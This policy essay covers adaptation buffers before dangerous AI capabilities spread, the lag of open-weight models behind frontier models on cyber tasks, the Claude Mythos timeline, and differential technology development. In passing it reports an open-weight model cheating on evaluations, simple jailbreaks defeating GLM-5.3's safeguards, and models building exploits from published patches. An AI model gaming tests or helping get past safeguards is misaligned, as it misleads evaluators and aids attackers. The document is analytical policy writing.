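Few people can use a dangerous AI capability when it first appears, because only a handful of developers can afford to build a model that has it. Other developers then reach the same level more cheaply, and sooner or later one of them publishes a model that anyone can download. In 2025, Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, called this delay an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what misusers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it, and ends when the capability is widely available:

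*adaptation buffer = warning before the capability appears + time from first appearance to wide availability*

Toner wants society to spend the buffer building protection. If that work starts as soon as the buffer does, the exposure window is what remains:

*exposure window = time the protection needs − adaptation buffer*

Every month that defenders wait before starting adds a month of exposure.

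### Why a fixed capability is hard to control

A government could try to control either the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Toner thinks controlling the frontier is much more realistic. Building the best model takes more computing power each year, so only a few organisations can do it. A fixed capability gets cheaper once somebody has achieved it, so the number of people a government would have to watch keeps growing.

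Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The danger from terrorists depends on a fixed level of capability, so a model that can help somebody make a virus remains dangerous after a better model comes out.

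The price of using a capability can fall very quickly. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares what pairs of models cost to run on cyber tasks that both always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, cost $12.50, or 45 times as much. For another pair, released four months apart, the difference was only 2.5-fold. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did much worse than Opus 4.5 in a long simulated attack, so its low price on easier tasks doesn't mean that the hardest ones have become cheap.

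Toner estimated that a capability requiring a world-class computing cluster would need only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that this takes a year or less.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are a convenient marker for the end of the buffer, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them once people have downloaded them. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched a Claude model from 93 days earlier.

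The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so an estimate depends partly on when it is made.

Estimates also depend on the tests. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At around the same time, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The lag can also differ between skills. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, was similar in overall ability to a closed model from December, but in cyberattack ability to one from February. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry,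 2026) tested its successor, GLM-5.3.

| Source | Date of estimate | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | Spring 2026 | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Computer attack | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Computer attack | 4 to 7 months |
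| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Computer attack | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | 3 months |

None of these estimates covers biology, and UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other skills. But if biological skill roughly keeps pace with general skill, the open-weight models of late 2026 are well ahead of the mid-2025 models that gave novices so little help in the laboratory trial. The lag can also be short for specialised design tools. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, and by November academics had published Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy. Predicting a molecule's shape isn't itself a dangerous skill, but the example suggests that biological models aren't especially hard to copy.

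### Why test scores can mislead

Developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models*, by Håvard Tveit Ihle and colleagues, compared results on 17 tests and found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Ihle and colleagues suspect that the gap is larger still in real work, though they call this speculation.

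Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) placed it well below the best American models at cyberattacks. Cheating can also inflate scores, as *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes in tests by the security company Irregular.

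Other errors make open-weight models look further behind than they are. Testers often run them through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower a score. Testers may also put less effort into getting a model's best performance than an attacker might.

Averages can also hide when a skill becomes usable. In the joint government tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, undefended company network in only 1 of 10 attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in 6 or 7. The closed models were much more reliable, but a patient attacker may need only one success. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that on another long test, no publicly evaluated model had solved anything by the end of 2025, closed models began to in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed by the summer.

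The scores also leave out the effect of safeguards, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards for the comparison. A criminal may find an older open-weight model that complies more useful than a newer closed model that refuses.

Finally, all these estimates give the age of closed models that open-weight models have already matched. Today's best closed models may stay ahead for a different length of time. UK AISI based its estimate of 4 to 7 months on closed models released by February 2026, and warned that the result didn't predict when open-weight models would match the much larger advance of April.

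### The case of Claude Mythos

That advance is the example of a buffer with the clearest dates. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. It exceeded the trend that AISI had been tracking, so outsiders had little precise warning. Nearly all of the buffer therefore had to come from the time between this model and the next ones like it.

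| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| By 30 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches part of its results in AISI's tests | At most 23 |
| 9 June | Anthropic has Claude Fable 5 on general sale | 63 |
| 12 June | The US government forces Anthropic to withdraw its two best models | 66 |
| 1 July | Both models return | 85 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back its weights | 129 |
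| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | 143 |
| 9 November | Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale, with safeguards | 216 |

The Commerce Department used export controls for the June withdrawal of two models, including Fable 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order lasted 19 days and did not bind Chinese developers. Z.ai gave its subscribers GLM-5.2 the day after the order was issued (Lambert, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, 2026). GLM-5.2 was weaker, so the order still limited access to stronger capabilities. But the government could remove Fable 5 only because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody could have recalled GLM-5.2 once people had downloaded it.

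The buffer ended in late August if GLM-5.3 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, as Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, treat it. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and has an interest in this conclusion, although CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Lee and Barry's estimate of six to seven months is somewhat longer than the 143 days between the two models, which may mean that GLM-5.3 is not quite as capable as Mythos Preview.

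### Was 143 days enough?

The 143 days were plenty for a company that owns its code and employs people to fix it, but far too few for much open-source software, where thousands of reported flaws still had no known patch in November. Other protections take longer. The table is based on the assumptions that another kind of dangerous capability would spread as quickly as Mythos Preview's did and that defenders would start work on the first day.

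| Protection | Time needed | Exposure after a 143-day buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical organisation installs an available software fix | About 90 days | None |
| New US rule on screening DNA orders takes full effect | 340 days | 197 days |
| Respirators and air cleaners for essential US workers, bought in a hurry | 1 year | 222 days |
| The same equipment at the lower price | 3 to 5 years | 2.6 to 4.6 years |
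| Delivery of a replacement power transformer | 120 weeks | Nearly 2 years |

Even the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can now learn from the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An organisation can't install an update it hasn't received, so part of the remedy is for software makers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

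The PHP emergency and other October disclosures led Lambert, a well-known supporter of open models, to reconsider. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert thinks people are now putting more effort into repairs, but expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

### What shortens the buffer

Competition was the first thing to shorten the time that Mythos Preview's capabilities stayed in few hands. Anthropic could keep the model from general sale, but it couldn't stop OpenAI from building GPT-5.5. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI had made its specialised cyber model more capable and less restrictive by late June, and that model beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on important tests.

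Theft could give someone a dangerous capability overnight, since a stolen copy of a model's weights has the same abilities as the original. Whether the capability then spread more widely would depend on what the thief did with it. A government that stole a model for its own use might guard it closely, while a criminal might sell or publish it.

Distillation is slower. A developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which can cost much less than discovering the same abilities independently. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed American official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain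 why Kimi K3 did so poorly at attacking software. If so, one plausible reason is that American companies block or restrict answers about such attacks, so an imitator has few examples to learn from. Restricting a skill would then delay other developers from copying it, as well as delaying direct misuse.

Once a model is openly released, its capabilities can't be restricted to a few hands again. Open release also helps defenders, which makes it harder to judge than theft. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems like this can stop millions of attacks. Henry Papadatos, of the risk organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.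 Both are probably right about the defenders they have in mind, since Hugging Face has many AI engineers and most hospitals have none.

### What lengthens it

Staged access gives defenders a model before the public gets it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describe how Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave vetted security partners early access. That was about a tenth of the 143 days. Anthropic and OpenAI go further by requiring organisations to register before using their strongest cyber models, with no end date.

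Z.ai objects to that approach. It argues in a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed companies. The objection has some merit, since poorly funded defenders are often the last to receive protection. But Z.ai's proposal also gives attackers the same tools, and critics told Reuters that its safeguards would be harder to enforce after release.

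Security against theft and safeguards against misuse keep a closed model's abilities away from most criminals after the model goes on sale, but they don't restrict a rival's model. The Next Web reports that the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models leaves out open-weight models.

Export controls on advanced chips affect the developers who are catching up. One American executive told Axios in June that China still lacked the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. Kimi K3 came out at most five weeks later, which suggests the controls slow Chinese developers without stopping them. The controls do even less to limit who can run a finished model. Toner notes that they can limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but not who puts eight chips in a basement.

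Better forecasting lengthens the buffer by giving defenders an earlier start. Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to providing such help. Governments therefore had well over a year's warning of that danger by the end of 2026, but they have bought few respirators in response.

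### Should governments try to stop the spread?

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states altogether. They argue that threats of retaliation can restrain powerful governments but not terrorists, so the only safe course is to deny terrorists the means to attack. They propose tracking advanced chips much as governments track uranium, guarding the weights of the strongest models, and having AI companies screen for malicious use the way DNA suppliers screen orders. Rival states might cooperate on this, because none of them wants terrorists to have these capabilities.

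Toner supports delaying the spread of a dangerous capability for a limited time, provided that defenders use the delay. She agrees that a single attack could be catastrophic and that society isn't ready for one, but she rejects the conclusion that access must stay closed indefinitely. As a capability gets cheaper, enforcement would have to reach more and more people, becoming more intrusive and less effective.

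In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object most to government controls that restrict companies before any harm has occurred, burden people who aren't responsible for it, and bypass normal lawmaking. Nuclear controls were enormously expensive, they argue, even though uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, so the same effort would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months. To delay it longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, license ordinary releases and perhaps control what researchers may publish. If a cheaper way to train models then appeared, a society that had relied on these controls would have little else to protect it.

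Kapoor and Narayanan offer the history of computer security as an alternative. Companies responded to worms by improving their software, paying people to report flaws, and using automated tools that were already far better than humans at finding some of them. Governments didn't respond by restricting computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had a clear advantage for a while and that earlier government action might have reduced the damage. They also accept milder measures, such as voluntary testing before release and limits on chip exports.

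Their explanation of why governments prefer controls is also the best argument against relying on their alternative. Protecting hospitals, schools and power grids takes money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. If governments are this slow to build protection, a few extra months matter more. But delay has little value if nobody uses it. An extra year would help a grid operator get new transformers only if it had already ordered them.

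The practical disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation actually want to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent theft and give defenders a head start, which is close to her own view. Hendrycks and colleagues mean something more permanent by the term, and their case is strongest for a capability so destructive that no affordable protection would be enough.

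Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail because the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much more dangerous. She worries most that AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and political turmoil.

In computer security, the buffers already overlap. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a stronger model for finding and fixing flaws, and limited it to authorised security researchers (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*). If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an open-weight model will match it between March and June 2027. Defenders had to start preparing for that open-weight model before they had finished the repairs from the Mythos Preview buffer.

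## Can protective technology be made to arrive first?

When several dangerous capabilities are approaching at once, delaying them one by one may not give defenders enough time. Governments and funders could also try to make protective technologies arrive first by speeding them up, slowing harmful ones, or both. Researchers call this differential technology development. The idea is more than twenty years old, but most programmes that apply it to AI are too new to show whether it works.

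### The idea and its two conditions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He saw little hope of permanently blocking a commercially useful technology, but thought people could affect how fast it developed and perhaps which technologies came before it. He therefore argued for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

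Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a proposal for research funders and regulators. Their summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, defines three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, such as software built into a machine that makes DNA to reject dangerous sequences. A defensive technology, such as a respirator, reduces the danger without changing the risky technology. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk, such as a solar farm that replaces a coal-fired power station.

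Substitutes help less against deliberate attacks than against accidents and side effects. Someone who burns coal wants electricity and will accept it from another source, but someone who wants to start an epidemic won't settle for a harmless virus. Substitutes could still help indirectly, because if vaccine researchers used harmless stand-ins wherever they could, fewer laboratories would hold dangerous viruses for someone to steal.

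The approach works only if people can foresee or identify a technology's effects and can change when it arrives relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. They have also become more modest about the idea. In 2022 they called it a principle of responsible innovation, but their 2023 revision describes it as one way to find options, which governments would then have to weigh against other concerns. The final version appeared in 2024 under a new name, *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

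### Clean energy as a test

Their leading example is low-emission energy, which meets the first condition well because governments had decades of warning about climate change. In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, which is still close to the best estimate.

The second condition is harder to meet, because markets tend to favour whichever technology is already ahead. Clancy explains this in *When technology goes bad* with a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. In the model, fossil fuels start out cheaper, so almost everyone uses them. Inventors then earn more by improving fossil fuels than by improving renewable energy, and the gap widens. A carbon tax and subsidies for clean research can reverse the process. Once renewable energy is cheaper, it attracts customers and inventors without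 further help.

Acting early matters a great deal in this model. Suppose clean technology starts half as productive as fossil fuels, and whichever of the two gets the research improves by 2 per cent a year. If a government redirects all the research to clean technology immediately, clean technology catches up in 35 years. If the government waits ten years, the gap grows and catching up takes another 45 years. Clean technology then draws level in year 55, twenty years later than if the government had acted immediately.

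There is good evidence that governments have changed the timing of solar power. Britain had no solar farms before 2010, when it began guaranteeing a fixed price for their electricity for 25 years. By one estimate, the guarantee produced at least 2.3 gigawatts of extra capacity by 2015. Another British scheme offered similar subsidies without the guaranteed price and created a much smaller market. When the government weakened the guarantee in 2016, growth fell sharply, according to the economist Srivastav. *Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies* (2026) examined about 7,000 patents from 12 European countries and found that public support also had a significant effect on solar innovation.

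Clean energy therefore meets both conditions, but it didn't arrive first. People had burned coal on an industrial scale for two centuries before solar power became cheap. The example shows that governments can bring a protective technology forward, but not that they can get it in place before the harm.

Solar power also has an advantage that many protections lack. Once it is cheap enough, people buy it because they want electricity. Hardly anyone wants DNA screening or a stockpile of respirators for its own sake, so somebody has to keep paying for them or make them compulsory.

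### Defensive acceleration

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It means building technologies that make it easier to defend against disease, physical attack, computer attack and manipulation, without giving more power to a central authority. Sandbrink and colleagues are mainly concerned with when technologies arrive, while Buterin is equally concerned with who controls them, because a government or company that protects everyone could also dominate everyone.

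AI safety researchers objected that building better defences might take decades, while dangerous AI might be only a few years away. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this the most compelling criticism and added two ways to slow AI down. The first is legal liability for the harm AI causes. It would fall mainly on users, but also on companies that build or offer AI, and perhaps on the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. Liability for owners would give a power company a strong reason to secure its network, but it could bankrupt a small hospital that couldn't afford security.

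Buterin's second, stronger measure is intended to pause AI at a critical moment by cutting the world's available computing power 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their continued use each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, which would make it hard for a government to exempt its own military.

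Buterin considers both measures temporary because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. Toner and Epoch AI expect capabilities to reach consumer hardware sooner than that, so defenders might have less time than he assumes.

In *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025, Buterin still wanted to slow the most advanced AI but opposed letting one developer get far ahead. He argued that defence is unrealistic when nobody else can keep up with the strongest system. He therefore wanted capable models to be widely available, though he didn't think open release justified speeding up frontier development. Open release is hard to combine with delay, since criminals and hospitals get access to an open-weight model on the same day.

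### Avoid, defend and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) assume that a dangerous capability will spread and ask how society can reduce the harm without changing the capability or who has it. Their framework traces the path from a harmful use of AI to its first harmful result, and then to the wider damage.

Society can intervene at each point. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, for instance by making it easier to catch and prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, as when AI finds and repairs flaws in a power company's software. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds, as backup power does for a hospital. The three steps correspond to the terms of a simple product:

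*expected damage = attempts × share that succeed × damage from each success*

Halving all three terms would cut the expected damage by seven-eighths. A society that couldn't improve its software could still halve the damage with better backups. This makes the framework more practical than a search for one decisive defence, although the three terms are not fully independent. For example, a determined attacker who fails at one hospital may try another.

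Bernardi and colleagues also ask why societies fail to adopt measures they know would work. People may not understand the danger, institutions may lack money or staff, and countries may fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood.

### What each measure would change

These proposals lead to five main kinds of measure, which affect different parts of the exposure window.

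| Measure | Date it moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | When a protection first works | Grants for software that repairs code |
| Purchasing commitment | When it first works and when it covers enough people | A promise to buy respirators for several years |
| Early access for defenders | When defenders finish their preparations | Release of a new model to software maintainers first |
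| Regulation | When enough organisations use the protection | Compulsory screening of DNA orders |
| Delay | When likely misusers gain access | A pause on industrial AI chips |

A purchasing commitment can be useful before anyone knows whether a product works. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine if regulators authorised it. Pfizer could then expand production while the trial was running. The government took little financial risk, because it would owe nothing for those doses if the vaccine failed.

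### What the programmes have delivered

The AI Cyber Challenge is one of the clearest attempts to build protective technology in advance. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced it in 2023. Bernardi and colleagues cite it as an example of acting before AI tools for finding software flaws became widespread. Teams built systems that find and repair such flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

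The table compares this programme with others of 2025 and 2026.

| Programme | Money committed | Delivered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams | Repairs for 43 of 70 planted flaws | Not measured by the contest |
| Anthropic's work on open-source flaws | $35 million in credits | 629 known patches by 2 November 2026 | 12% of the flaws it had reported |
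| US protection against drones | $250 million in grants | 61 officers trained at the FBI centre by July 2026 | 46 of about 18,000 police agencies |
| US screening of DNA orders | None yet for the agency doing much of the work | Policy issued in November 2026 | Federally funded buyers, in full from about October 2027 |

Private money has gone to the same cause. In 2026 Buterin committed cryptocurrency worth about $43 million to work that includes tools for security and personal autonomy, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. 80,000 Hours describes a programme in which the investor Entrepreneur First paid the living costs of founders of defensive companies for 12 weeks, in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Such sums can start companies and support open-source projects, but they are small compared with the cost of deployment. If all of Buterin's $43 million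 went on respirators and air cleaners for essential American workers, it would pay for about 5 per cent of the cheaper plan.

The programmes have produced working tools, patches and rules, but the coverage of these measures is low or unknown. Research grants and prizes usually pay for a first working version. Someone else then has to pay for installation, training and maintenance, and often nobody has agreed to do so.

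### Did any programme change the order?

The AI Cyber Challenge is an uncertain example of protective technology being made to arrive first. Its systems were repairing software automatically eight months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The share of planted flaws they found rose from 37 per cent in the 2024 semi-final to 77 per cent in the final. The contest probably helped, but nobody knows how much of the gain would have happened without it, because the teams had built their systems around commercial AI models that were improving anyway.

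Automatic repair also covered too little. Maintainers still had thousands of unpatched flaws in November 2026, so protection did not arrive first in the sense that matters for safety.

To show that a programme sped up a protection, researchers must estimate when the protection would have arrived otherwise. If they claim that the programme also changed the order, they must establish that the harm came second but would have come first without the programme. In the hypothetical case where exposure lasted from month 12 to month 30, a programme that achieved adequate coverage by month 20 would cut the exposure from 18 months to 8. That would be a large benefit, but the harm would still arrive first.

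The solar evidence meets the first of these standards, but none of the recent programmes has yet met the second. Britain's radar chain comes closest among the older cases, because the government began building it before the air raids it was meant to detect.

### Could protective work make matters worse?

Protective research can help attackers, because a system that repairs flaws must first find them, and a published repair can show where the flaw was. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such tools favour attack or defence overall, and suggests looking at who is using them and what they could damage. Funders can also favour protections that are of almost no use to an attacker, such as air filters, backup power and spare transformers. When a tool will inevitably be useful for both attack and defence, defenders can get it first.

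The effects of a protection are also hard to predict. *Thinking Out Loud*, a commentary on Sandbrink and colleagues' proposal, points out that large cars protect their occupants but endanger people in smaller ones, and that flood barriers can increase erosion nearby. A well-protected country might also take more risks with dangerous technology, because other countries would suffer most of the consequences. Prediction is even harder with AI because, as Bernardi and colleagues note, it often causes harm much less directly than smoking or carbon emissions do.

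Funders don't need to predict everything if they choose protections that would be useful in many possible futures. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would reduce ordinary respiratory disease even if nobody released an engineered virus. Bernardi and colleagues recommend measuring each new protection's effects once it is in use, then expanding, changing or dropping it. This approach works for harms that start small, but not for a catastrophe that comes without warning.

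A third danger is that work on defensive AI could speed up AI in general. Anthropic could offer Mythos Preview to defenders only because it had built a model that was also very good at attacking. Buterin likewise warns that work to make AI safer can end up making it more capable. The effect on exposure depends on both dates:

*change in exposure window = months by which harm comes sooner − months by which protection comes sooner*

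A programme that brings protection forward by 10 months and the harm forward by 4 shortens the window by 6 months, but one that does the reverse lengthens it by 6. A company that says its new model will help defenders should therefore explain why the model won't speed up attackers even more. The objection applies much less to giving defenders an existing model, and hardly at all to respirators.

### What does delay cost?

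Delaying a better AI model by a year could also delay the medicines it would have helped to discover. Bernardi and colleagues point out that limiting a model's abilities only in virology could still hinder scientists who are trying to fight disease.

Clancy describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI raises growth in income per person from 2 to 10 per cent a year, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. If people gain equally from every doubling of income, they would choose to run the AI for 40 years, despite a one-in-three chance of extinction. If their wellbeing has an upper limit, so that extra income matters less and less, they would stop after four or five years. People who agree about the risk can therefore still disagree about how much delay is worthwhile.

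In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth could make humanity safer. Richer societies spend more on safety, so growing quickly could shorten the dangerous period before they spend enough. But this depends on societies turning their wealth into protection. The United States can already afford respirators for its essential workers, but there is no evidence that it has enough of them.

These models support selective delay, which holds back a specific danger while people complete a specific protection, better than a general slowdown.

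### What if there is no adequate defence?

Changing the order of invention can't solve the problem if effective protection is impossible or unaffordable. Bostrom explored this possibility in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future draw might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

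Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation changes how it governs itself. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* records that he defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime, and no world authority can reliably stop every state.

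Even very good ordinary protection can fail in such a world. If a technology let any individual destroy a city and one person in a million wanted to, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 potential attackers. A defence that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still let eight through. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far more preventive policing and global governance. In an extreme version of that policing, authorities would watch everyone all the time.

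The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that a technology may be devastating only if it arrives before the defenses against it. An engineered virus is much less dangerous to a society that can already stop it, and broad scientific progress might provide the means to do so without anyone planning it. This is an argument for differential technology development as well as against universal surveillance. But it assumes that an effective defense exists and that people deploy it in time, and there is still no effective defense against nuclear missiles.

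Buterin objects more to Bostrom's remedy, worldwide surveillance, than to his diagnosis. Such a system would be dangerous if a government abused it or a powerful AI took it over, and states that feared each other might never agree to build one. Buterin would rather make potential victims harder to harm ("armor the sheep") than "hunt down all the wolves". Protecting potential victims is the better first choice wherever it is possible, but it does not address Bostrom's hardest case.

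Bostrom's position is more conditional than some critics suggest. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom considers the case for surveillance and global governance only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely, and that he also discusses their dangers. Nobody knows how likely the hypothesis is. If a technology seems to have no defence, narrower measures such as delaying it, controlling scarce materials and deterring states would at least be worth trying before universal surveillance.

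### Why deployment may be the better target

Many useful protections already exist, so deploying them is often the quickest way to shorten the exposure window. In the hypothetical case with 18 months of exposure, inventing the protection at the same time as the harm would have shortened the exposure by only 3 months, while halving the deployment lag would have shortened it by 13.5.

Deploying existing protections also avoids some of the objections to steering invention. People usually know what these protections do, and installing them rarely gives attackers a new ability or speeds up AI. Deployment can still help after the harmful technology has begun to spread, as Sandbrink and colleagues recognise in their own approach.

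Road safety shows how much a law can increase the use of a protective technology. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing, and credits seatbelts among other measures. Volvo introduced the modern seatbelt in 1959, but Britain did not require people in front seats to wear one until 1983. After 24 years of voluntary use, about 40 per cent of people in front seats wore one, and the law raised that share to more than 90 per cent within a few months.

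The equivalent steps today would be to extend DNA screening to all buyers, purchase respirators, order spare transformers, and pay people to check and install software fixes. All of these can be done without a scientific breakthrough, but they require budgets that last for years and officials who will answer for the results even if no attack comes.

Research still matters where no good protection exists, as with an unfamiliar family of viruses. It also matters where attackers adapt, as Russia did when it switched to jet-powered drones.
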